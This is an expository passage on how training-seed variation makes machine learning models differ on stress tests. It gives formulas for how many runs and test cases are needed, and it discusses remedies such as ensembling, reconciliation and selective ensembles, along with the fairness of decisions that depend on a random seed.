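Most of the variation in stress-test accuracy came from pretraining. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variance. They had chosen those seven to cover the full range of results, which tends to inflate the share. For 43 models chosen at random, with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 74%. Neither the starting weights nor the data order was good or bad by itself. When the researchers swapped them among ten runs, a run's original score didn't predict how its weights would do with another data order, or how its data order would do with other weights.

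To find the cause, the researchers copied parts of a good model into two poor ones before and during fine-tuning. They also trained the poor models to match the good model's *internal representation* (the numbers one of its middle layers computes for each input), which raised their stress-test accuracy from below 0.1 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs during pretraining brought their predictions closer to its own but left stress-test accuracy at 0.07. Two models can therefore give similar answers on familiar data but differ in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

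These results come from a synthetic world, and Yang and Park replicated only part of them in real language models. They fine-tuned ten seeds each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M on invented facts about where people live. In the test, models had to combine two facts they had learned separately, a person's city and that city's country. In the weakest Pythia-160M model, copying a deep layer's representation from a strong model raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that kept the weak model close to its own original representation raised it to only 0.26. In the Pythia-410M models, copying beat the control in 22 of 24 comparisons at the two deepest layers tested, but copying shallower layers added little or nothing.

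The replication supports the claim about copying representations, but ten seeds per size are too few to estimate how often large differences arise. The ten larger models also include van der Wal and colleagues' two failed runs, so they aren't all equally accurate. Yang and Park leave open whether the same effects occur in much larger models.

In the synthetic world, ordinary accuracy predicted stress-test accuracy better when the researchers limited how quickly the internal representation could change during fine-tuning. The correlation between the two rose from 0.51 to 0.67. With the limit, models with poor representations did badly even on ordinary examples, and ordinary accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Without it, these models could reshape their representations until they fitted the training task, so ordinary accuracy didn't distinguish them as well from models with better representations.

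## How many training runs to test

The number of runs needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models with different seeds, and only 15 reached an accuracy of 0.30 or more on mixed groups of cities. A developer who trained just ten would have had a 57% chance of getting no model that accurate, but five runs would usually have been enough to show that most models did badly.

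A developer who only wants to know whether one finished model is safe to use doesn't need to rerun training and should spend the money on more test cases for that model. Reruns provide information about the training pipeline, such as how often it produces a bad model, how much its models differ, and whether it is better than another pipeline.

### Catching an occasional failure

Suppose a share p of a pipeline's runs would fail a stress test. The chance that k independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᵏ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs

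k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed | Chance that five runs all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 20% | 14 | 33% |
| 10% | 29 | 59% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% |

The formula also applies to rare successes. A researcher would need 54 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one of Yang and Park's better models, which made up 5.4% of the total.

If all k runs pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. The exact bound is 26% after ten runs, 9.5% after 30 and 3% after 100. For example, none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned models scored above 4% on passive sentences, so probably no more than about 3% of further fine-tunings of the same BERT network would score above 4%.

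A single failure shows that failures happen but is weak evidence of how often. If one run in ten fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability p is 0.3% to 45%.

These calculations assume that the stress test always identifies a failing run. If it does so only with probability q, the developer should replace p with pq. When 10% of runs fail and the test identifies 80% of them, the number of runs needed rises from 29 to 36.

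### Estimating the spread

If scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true between-run standard deviation runs from

s√[(K − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s√[(K − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅],

where s is the estimate from K runs and the χ² values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Average range, in standard deviations |
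|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 5.0 |

The range grows with the number of runs, as the last column shows, so a range from ten runs can't be compared directly with one from 100. A researcher with 100 runs who wants to compare them with someone else's ten can repeatedly draw ten of the 100 at random and average the ranges of those draws.

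Comparing the spread of two pipelines also takes many runs. With ten runs of each, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 runs of each, the ratio has to be about 1.45. So ten runs of each are unlikely to show that a change to the pipeline has reduced the spread by a third.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed fails when a few runs behave very differently from the rest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for its three runs and interprets them as a sign of occasional collapse rather than symmetric variation. If one run in ten collapses, five runs will usually include no collapse, and their standard deviation will be misleadingly small.

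### Runs that share a pretrained network

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are not independent draws from the full pipeline. Suppose a developer pretrains k networks, fine-tunes each one m times, and finds that the pretraining seed accounts for a share ρ of the variance in scores. The average score is then as precise as it would be with

effective runs = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

runs that each had a new seed at both stages. With five pretraining seeds, 20 fine-tunings each and ρ = 0.9, this is 100/18.1, or only about 5.5 runs. The 90% is Yang and Park's figure for hand-picked networks. With their 74% for randomly chosen ones, it would be 6.6 runs.

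The same set of models can have a different effective sample size on each test. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of five pretrained BERT models 20 times. The pretraining seed accounted for about 16% of the variance on HANS and 55% on spelling errors, so the 100 resulting models are equivalent to about 24 independent runs on HANS but only nine on spelling errors. The sample size for estimating how much pretrained networks differ is five on either test.

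Shared pretraining also weakens a bound based on zero failures or successes. In one experiment, Yang and Park pretrained models on data that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, then trained them on the missing relations. None of the 25 runs did well on mixed groups, and Yang and Park report a 95% upper bound of 11% on the success rate. But the 25 runs came from five pretrained networks with five fine-tuning seeds each. If the pretrained network largely determines success, there were only five independent trials, and the bound is about 45%.

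The best number of fine-tunings per network depends on cost as well as ρ. If pretraining one network costs c_p and fine-tuning it once costs c_f, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

m = √[(c_p/c_f) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

When pretraining costs 100 times as much as fine-tuning, the best m is about 3 for ρ = 0.9 and 23 for ρ = 0.16. When the pretrained networks are free to download, as the 25 MultiBERTs are, it is better to fine-tune every network once before fine-tuning any again. Fine-tuning each network a second time then lets the developer separate the two sources of variance.

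### Resampling seeds and test cases together

The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues redraws both the seeds and the test cases with replacement and recalculates the average score each time. The spread of these averages over, say, 1,000 repetitions approximates the combined uncertainty from the choice of seeds and test cases.

In a nested design, the researcher draws only pretraining seeds and averages the results of all the fine-tuning runs for each one. Twenty fine-tuning runs of one pretrained network therefore count as a single observation.

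When the researcher tests whether one method is better than another, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the other method has the better average score. In each repetition, both methods must use the same sampled test cases, but the researcher samples their seeds separately unless the models come in pairs.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to a method for reducing gender bias in how models resolve pronouns. They continued pretraining each of the 25 networks on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation between the models' bias and the gender balance of occupations fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The correlations before and after this extra training overlapped across seeds, but comparing each network with its own earlier version removed much of the variation between seeds.

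They also pretrained 25 new networks from scratch on the altered text, which gave an average correlation of 0.19. The difference from 0.26 was not significant when they resampled both seeds and occupations (p = 0.13). Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and only the 60 occupations gave p = 0.053. These smaller p-values are misleading for a general claim because each leaves out the uncertainty from sampling either the occupations or the seeds.

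Pairing can make a small number of runs informative. Sellam and colleagues used five seeds and found that doubling the length of pretraining raised MNLI accuracy from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001). However, their proof that their resampling method works assumes many seeds and many test cases. With five seeds, the method underestimates the seeds' contribution to the standard error by about 11%, so p-values close to the significance threshold deserve caution.

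### False claims that one method is better

A standard significance test on two trained models checks whether those particular models differ. Researchers often treat the result as evidence about the methods that produced them, but two models trained by the same method can also differ significantly.

Suppose a researcher trains the same pipeline twice, changing only the random seed. The true accuracy of its runs has a standard deviation of one point, and one model is right and the other wrong on 7% of cases. A standard significance test will declare the two models different about 21% of the time with 500 test cases and about 72% of the time with 10,000. The larger test set detects the real difference between the two models more reliably, but that difference comes entirely from the seed.

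In *Random effects during training*, Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024) used 50 seeds to train nnU-Net, a standard system for outlining structures in medical scans, on brain tumors, the hippocampus and the heart. Depending on the task, the best seed did significantly better than 0% to 76% of the others on held-out scans. Choosing the best of 50 exaggerates the problem, but researchers do something similar when they publish their best run.

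In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2024) retrained published algorithms for detecting cancer and outlining organs. They argue that comparisons between training methods typically ignore variation between runs and therefore wrongly report significant improvements. For pancreatic cancer detection, the standard deviation of AUC between runs was 0.022 on 188 test cases, larger than many improvements researchers might want to report.

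Sanchez and colleagues calculated how large an improvement has to be before it is convincing. They call a claim doubtful if there is at least a 5% chance that the method with the lower score is really as good or better. An earlier analysis, which ignored seed variation, had found this problem in 86% of classification papers and 53% of papers on outlining structures in images. Sanchez and colleagues added the seed variance of each method, δ_A² and δ_B², to the squared standard error:

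SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here, s_A and s_B measure how much each method's score varies from case to case, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of test cases. More test cases shrink the first term but not the other two.

Sanchez and colleagues' simulations suggest that when each method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, a difference between two single runs has to exceed about three points to be convincing. Their settings for Dice scores imply a threshold of about 3.5 points with 100 test cases, 2.5 with 1,000 and 2.3 with an unlimited number, so a one-point improvement is unconvincing whatever the size of the test set.

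These thresholds may be too strict for large test sets, because the seed standard deviations come from small ones. Researchers can also average over K runs of each method, which divides the seed terms δ_A² and δ_B² by K.

To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

runs of each method, where σ is the between-run standard deviation. If σ is one point, this means 3 runs of each method for a three-point difference, 6 for two points, 21 for one point and 84 for half a point. The formula treats σ as known, so the smaller numbers should be increased by one or two. If the runs come in pairs whose scores have a correlation of r, the number falls by a factor of 1 − r.

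*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applied this formula to its Greek reasoning experiments. It would have taken about 11 runs of each training method to confirm the largest difference between methods, 6.3 points, and about 40 runs of each to confirm a 3.2-point difference. The researchers lacked the resources for either. Retraining with new seeds led them to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down.

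They estimate that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error usually quoted for a test of this size, which was ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points. The interval for the between-run standard deviation starts at 2.3 points, so training variation was probably larger than sampling error, but three runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

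The researchers did find that adding a second phase of training changed accuracy by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), an estimate based on 15 separately trained models. This is only slightly larger than the 6.3-point difference they could not distinguish from chance, but the evidence for it is much stronger because the 6.3-point difference came from a single run of each method.

### What the main studies could detect

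The table applies the earlier formulas to studies that trained a model repeatedly. The third column gives the smallest share of failing runs that each study had a 95% chance of detecting. The last column gives the interval for the between-run standard deviation, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Study and what varied | Runs | Failure share | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
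| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuning seed | 3 | 63% | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| Bajwa and colleagues, seed for a DNA model | 5 | 45% | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, seed for each type of kidney-injury model | 5 | 45% | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, BERT pretraining seed | 5 | 45% | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, fine-tuning seed for retinal or skin images | 10 | 26% | 0.69 to 1.83 |
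| Van der Wal and colleagues, pretraining seed for each model size | 10 | 26% | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| Sellam and colleagues, pretraining seed | 25 | 11% | 0.78 to 1.39 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, BiT fine-tuning | 30 | 10% | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 seed | 50 | 6% | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| *Random effects during training*, seed for each task | 50 | 6% | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| McCoy and colleagues, fine-tuning seed | 100 | 3% | 0.88 to 1.16 |
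| Yang and Park, pretraining seed | 278 | 1% | 0.92 to 1.09 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, variants in eye-pressure scores | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.96 to 1.05 |

The medical studies that trained five or ten models could detect common problems but might miss rare ones. If one in ten skin classifiers failed badly on dark skin, a set of ten would include none of them 35% of the time. Testing many runs has limits too. McCoy and colleagues' models all came from one BERT network, and the eye-pressure scores used randomly chosen genetic variants.

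### Dividing a budget between runs and test cases

For an average score over K runs and n test cases,

SE² = σ²/K + V/n + W/(Kn),

where σ² is the variance of true accuracy between runs, V measures how much the cases differ in difficulty, and W is the variance from individual runs getting individual cases right or wrong by chance. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is 90% accurate, two runs disagree on 10% of cases, and true accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between runs. Then V is 0.04 and W is 0.05, which gives the following standard errors.

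| Runs | 500 test cases | 5,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

With five runs and 500 cases, ten times as many cases would halve the standard error, while ten times as many runs would reduce it by only about a sixth. The number of runs matters more when comparing two methods on the same cases, because cases that are hard for one method are usually hard for the other, so much of the V term cancels.

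A developer with a small budget can begin with five runs and apply every stress test to each. This will probably reveal any failure that affects half the runs. If two runs already differ by more than the application can tolerate, and test-set noise can't explain the gap, the developer doesn't need to train more models to show that the pipeline is unreliable. If all five pass, the developer can continue to 14 runs and then 29, stopping at the first failure.

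Stopping early is safe when looking for failures, but not when comparing methods. Checking after every run and stopping at the first significant difference leads to more false claims, so the number of runs should be fixed in advance. A five-run pilot may underestimate σ, the standard deviation across runs, by a factor of nearly three, and the number of runs needed grows with σ². Planning with the 80% upper confidence limit for σ, about 1.6 times the pilot estimate, is safer but requires about 2.4 times as many runs.

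With a larger budget, the developer should also vary pretraining. A pilot with five pretraining seeds and three fine-tunings of each gives a rough estimate of ρ, which determines how to divide the remaining runs between the two stages. If a failure in 5% of runs would be unacceptable, the developer should aim for 59 independent runs. A developer who can't afford to pretrain can use published sets of networks such as the MultiBERTs or PolyPythias.

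Subgroups often have too few test cases. If two runs disagree on 15% of patients in a group of 100 and the real standard deviation between runs is two points, ten runs are too few to detect that variation reliably. Increasing the group to 1,000 patients would help about as much as increasing the runs to 50.

In a yes-or-no task, noise and real divergence contribute equally when

n = D/(2σ²),

where D is the disagreement rate. In this example, that is about 190 patients, the same size as for the skin-tone groups. Below that number, collecting more cases is usually the better investment, unless training is very cheap. Well above it, more cases add little, and the developer learns more from new runs.

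## What to do when the models disagree

When training runs differ by more than test-set noise can explain, the developer has to decide which model to use, if any. The choice depends on whether the differences affect a behavior that the application requires. The models in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* had quite different coefficients, but they all made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Their errors largely overlapped, and they disagreed only about people close to the decision threshold. A developer might need to address those disagreements, but not the variation in coefficients itself.

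The table lists the options, starting with those that require no retraining.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The spread is no larger than noise would produce | Collect more test cases before acting on it |
| The divergence is real but affects no required behavior | Use any of the models |
| Some models clearly meet the requirement | Select one and test it on new data |
| Every model makes errors, mostly on different cases | Average the models |
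| Few or no models meet the requirement | Add a constraint or new data, then retrain |
| The models disagree on a few cases that a person can judge | Refer those cases to the person |
| Nothing above produces an acceptable system | Withhold the model |

### Why the best run looks better than it is

Suppose an application requires 80% accuracy in a subgroup, and ten runs all have a true accuracy of 78%. If the subgroup has 100 test patients and two runs typically disagree on 15% of them, the runs' scores will vary through noise alone, with a standard deviation of √(0.15/200), or 2.7 percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 82% on average and appear to meet the requirement.

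If real differences and noise both follow bell curves, the chosen run keeps only part of its lead over the average run:

expected real lead = observed lead × (real variance) / (real variance + noise variance).

In the earlier example of a two-class test with 500 cases, noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If the observed standard deviation across runs is 2.5 points, the best of ten runs will score about 3.8 points above average, and about 3.2 points of that lead will be real. If the observed standard deviation is 1.1 points, the best run will score about 1.7 points above average, but only about 0.3 points of that lead will be real.

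The developer therefore needs one set of cases for choosing a model and another for the final test, with no patient in both. The final score is a fair estimate because the final cases played no part in the choice. If the chosen model fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same final cases, the bias starts to return.

Choosing among models by ordinary accuracy usually gains little, as Jordan's image networks showed. Among 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT, the top 15% on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. Stress tests often reveal larger real differences, so a seed that does well on one is more likely to do well again.

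### Choosing seeds for certified robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how far such choices carry over. *Certified robustness* is the share of inputs for which software can prove that no pixel change up to a stated size will alter the network's answer. The software had only five minutes per input, so a missing proof doesn't always mean the network is vulnerable.

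Researchers trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of Mars, changing only the random seed within each group. Training stopped when a network reached a set accuracy, which helps explain why accuracy hardly varied. For the digit networks, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy and up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. For the Mars networks, the figures were 0.198 and up to 11.8 points.

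Le and Cao then split the 100 test inputs into halves and correlated the networks' scores on the two. In the text, they report correlations of 96.3% for digits and 45.5% for Mars. The detailed results, which cover several sizes of pixel change, range from 96.6% to 98.9% for digits and from 31.1% to 83.4% for Mars. A developer who picked the most robust network on one half would have kept nearly all of its lead on the other half for digits, but could have lost most of it for Mars.

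Noise may explain much of this contrast. With 100 inputs, noise could account for at most about 3% of the variance between digit networks at the pixel change that separated them most, but up to two thirds of the variance between Mars networks at the pixel change with the weakest correlation. A larger test set might therefore make the choice among Mars networks much more reliable. Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The 95% interval for a correlation of 31% runs from about −40% to 79%.

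Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed even when it really does perform better than the others. They argue that this amounts to tuning the seed after validation, and that a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. A final test on new data addresses the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, because a model can pass one stress test and fail another that nobody thought to run. The seed also has to be chosen again after every retraining, since one that worked well with the old data may not work well with the new.

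### When averaging helps

Averaging needs no labels from the stress test. Let f₁, …, f_K be the models' predictions for a case with outcome y, and let f̄ be their average. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fₖ − y)² − average of (fₖ − f̄)².

Averaging the models' predictions gives a squared error that is never larger than the models' average squared error, and is smaller whenever the models disagree. But it can still be larger than the best model's error.

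D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging models' predictions may not work well when only some of the models have learned the required behavior. They compared the averaged predictions of up to 50 ResNet-50 networks with those of the best single network. Averaging improved accuracy on both ordinary photographs and the stress tests. But the more the networks varied on a stress test, the more of them it took to beat the best one, and on pixelated images even all 50 together failed to beat it.

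The earlier results suggest why. On pixelated images, the best of the 50 networks would typically score more than five points above the average network, so averaging would have to add that much to match it. Almost none of this lead came from test-set noise. However, a developer can use this lead only after learning that pixelation is the fault to expect.

Majority voting can do worse than the best single model when most models share a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models averaged 19% accuracy on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, and the best model scored 66%. A majority vote could have scored at most 38%, because more than half the models must be right on every pair the vote gets right.

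D'Amour compares averaging models that disagree to averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well, which rarely gives the right answer. In the example of the two hypothetical epidemics, the peaks were 23% and 40% of the population, and the average of about 32% is wrong for both diseases. A developer can reduce this risk by averaging only models that have passed the required stress tests. If running several models takes too much computation, the developer can train a single model to imitate them, as in DEGU.

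### Constraining the pipeline

If few runs behave as required, the developer can make the requirement part of training. For a contrastive test in which an edit should not affect the output, training could minimize

(ordinary training loss) + λ × average of [f(x) − f(x′)]²,

where x′ is the edited version of x and λ sets the weight of the requirement. Removing a suspect input is a simpler constraint, and the kidney-injury model trained without timestamps lost no ordinary accuracy.

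D'Amour and colleagues expect that result whenever underspecification is the main problem. A clear loss of ordinary accuracy would instead suggest structural failure. A badly chosen penalty could also cause such a loss, so the developer should try more than one value of λ.

Targeted augmentation imposes a requirement by changing the training examples. For example, swapping gendered pronouns in the pretraining text reduced gender bias in Sellam and colleagues' language models. Augmentation may also make runs more alike. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, removing random cropping and flipping lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. Removing 80% of the training images instead lowered accuracy by a similar amount, but variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with the smaller training set. Jordan measured this variance on ordinary images, so stress-test scores might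 respond differently.

Models can still disagree after developers add constraints. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites evidence that deep networks remain flexible enough to do so even under further selection criteria. Some constraints may increase disagreement. According to *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), earlier research found that requiring equal treatment of groups can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary. A constraint can still succeed if the remaining disagreement doesn't affect the required behavior. To check this, the developer has to retrain the constrained pipeline with several seeds and run a stress test that wasn't used in training. Copying a good model's internal representation, as Yang and Park did, needs the same check.

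### Labeling the cases in dispute

Labels from a new hospital or camera are expensive, and the most informative ones are often those for cases on which the models disagree. In a yes-or-no task, two models are either both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so those cases reveal nothing about which model is more accurate. If the models disagree on a share D of cases, and model A is right on a share w of those, then

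accuracy of A − accuracy of B = D × (2w − 1).

If two models disagree on 10% of a large unlabeled set and a specialist labels 200 randomly chosen disputed cases, the standard error of the accuracy gap is about 0.7 points. With 200 cases chosen at random from the whole set, it is 2.2 points, and reducing it to 0.7 would take about 2,000 labels. However, labeling only disputed cases misses errors that both models make, so the developer also needs a random sample to estimate how accurate either model is. DivDis also used a small number of labels from the new data to choose between its heads.

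Labels can also help correct the models, as in a method by Roth and colleagues. Suppose model A's predicted risks exceed model B's by at least ε for every case in some group. Their average predictions for that group then differ by at least ε, so the true rate must differ from at least one of the averages by ε/2 or more. Labeled cases can show which model needs correcting.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, developed a practical version. Their program finds the two models that disagree most on held-out data and identifies the one with the larger error where they disagree. It then shifts that model's predictions by

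λ × (observed rate − model's average) + (1 − λ) × (average of all models − model's average).

Suppose the worse model predicts an average risk of 70% for the disputed cases, all the models together predict 50%, and 45% of the cases turn out positive. With λ = 0.5, the program lowers the worse model's predictions by 22.5 points, to an average of 47.5%. It keeps the change only if the model's error falls by a set amount, and then applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

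The researchers tested reconciliation on 25 models for each of four tasks, including predicting income and reoffending. The share of predictions that differed by more than five points between two models fell by 90.5% to 99.8%. Compared with simple averaging, accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6%. But a measure of error among similar cases improved by only 1.3% to 5.1%, because reconciliation doesn't correct mistakes that the models share. The results don't show how well the method would work for reruns at a new hospital, because the models came from several algorithms and the test data came from the same source as the training data.

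### Answering only when the models agree

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a *selective ensemble*, which combines several models trained with different seeds and counts their votes on each case. A two-sided binomial test checks whether the most popular answer's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If the p-value is above a threshold, usually 5%, the ensemble gives no answer.

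At the 5% threshold, an ensemble of ten models answers only if at least nine agree, because a vote of nine to one has a p-value of 0.021, while eight to two gives 0.109. If six of the ten models flag a patient, the patient gets no automatic answer. An ensemble of five models never answers, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. With 20 models, 15 votes are enough.

The test guarantees that, for any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the one most of the pipeline's models would give. Black and colleagues tried it on seven datasets, training 200 or 500 models for each and drawing ensembles from them. When two selective ensembles both answered, they never disagreed. The table shows four of the datasets, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

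| Task | Cases on which single models disagreed | No answer with 10 models | No answer with 20 models | Accuracy when 10 models answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, Germany | 57% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 81% |
| Income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 86% |
| Dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 69% |
| Type of colon tissue | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 94% |

On the three datasets not shown, ensembles of ten abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases. The German credit data were an outlier, probably because they included only about 800 examples.

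The method's main weakness is that ten models from the same pipeline can agree on a mistake, as McCoy and colleagues' models did on almost every passive sentence. On the warfarin data, the ensemble abstained on only 5% of patients, but nearly a third of its answers were wrong. Selective ensembles make answers less dependent on the seed, but the developer still has to check whether those answers are correct.

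### Who bears the abstentions

A low overall abstention rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose an ensemble abstains on 3% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and on 13% of the rest. The overall rate is only 4%, but patients in the smaller group are more than four times as likely to get no answer. Haghighat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that disagreement between models disproportionately affects minorities. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent crime, predictions for African-American defendants were about twice as likely to depend on the choice of model.

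Abstention may lead to better care than an automatic answer if a specialist sees the patient the same day, but it may delay treatment if the patient joins a waiting list. The developer should therefore report how often the system abstains in each group, how long those patients wait and how accurate the eventual decisions are.

The random seed may still affect the decision when a case is referred to a person, because that person may see one model's prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research has rarely tested whether differences between models affect the decisions people make with the models' help. A clinic could show the doctor how the models' votes were split instead of a single risk estimate. If no specialist is available and the remaining errors are serious, the developer should withhold the model.

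### Does a decision that depends on a seed wrong anyone?

Someone refused a loan might object that another equally accurate model would have approved it. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person. They call a decision arbitrary if the procedure behind it serves the lender's own goals less well than an available alternative. An arbitrary refusal is unfortunate, but lenders have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own goals efficiently. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for broken promises, applicants who relied on announced criteria, and settings such as criminal justice, where people are owed accurate decisions.

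By this definition, a loan refusal may not be arbitrary even if it depends on the random seed used to train the model. If all the available models are equally accurate for the lender's applicants, no other model would serve the lender better.

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) reply that accuracy can no longer justify refusing the loan either, since an equally accurate model would have approved it. They read US credit law as meant to prevent arbitrary decisions even when the applicant can turn to another lender. Creel and Hellman offer a different explanation for laws that require lenders to give reasons. Even if there is no general right to a nonarbitrary decision, those reasons can expose racial discrimination, help applicants correct false records and show them how to qualify later.

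Black, Raghavan and Barocas also see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a lender with several equally accurate models can choose the one with the smallest disparities between groups without losing accuracy. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom they cite, argues that this wrongs nobody, because no applicant is entitled to a particular model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal duty to search for equally accurate models with smaller disparities.

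Choosing the run with the smallest measured disparity has the same selection bias as choosing the run with the best stress-test score, and the bias is worse when groups are small. Two groups can also have the same average outcome and still be treated unequally. Suppose every run approves half of the applicants in each of two groups, but always approves the same people in one group and different people in the other each time. Only the second group's decisions depend on the seed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes work by Cooper and colleagues showing that apparent fairness can be misleading for this reason.

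Creel and Hellman object when many institutions make the same arbitrary decision. Suppose 60% of the models that a pipeline could produce would reject a particular applicant. If ten lenders all use the same model from this pipeline, the applicant has a 60% chance of being rejected by all ten. If each lender trains its own model with a new seed, that chance falls to 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%, although the expected number of rejections is still six. New seeds don't help an applicant whom every model would reject. Creel and Hellman also warn that models trained on the same data may make the same errors even when different companies build them.

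One proposed remedy is randomization, which *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends for scarce goods but warns against in criminal justice. Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish a deliberate lottery, which needs a reason, from a choice that nobody considered. A seed left at its default value is usually an unconsidered choice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Randomization can also reduce accuracy. When Haghighat and colleagues picked one of their 25 models at random for each case, accuracy was 1.0% to 4.2% lower than with averaging.

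Reconciling the models' predictions gives applicants a better justification for a decision than the choice of random seed, because labeled cases support each correction. But if every lender reconciled its models on the same data, they might all reject the same people. The case for reconciliation is therefore stronger when an institution needs one consistent decision than when applicants benefit from several independent chances.

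Medical decisions differ from lending because a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest. Creel and Hellman note that when a decision-maker has such a duty, the wrong is failing to fulfill it, not the arbitrariness itself. By that reasoning, a hospital could wrong a patient by relying on one untested training run when it could reasonably have checked whether other runs gave different answers, even if the patient has no general right to a decision that doesn't depend on a random seed.
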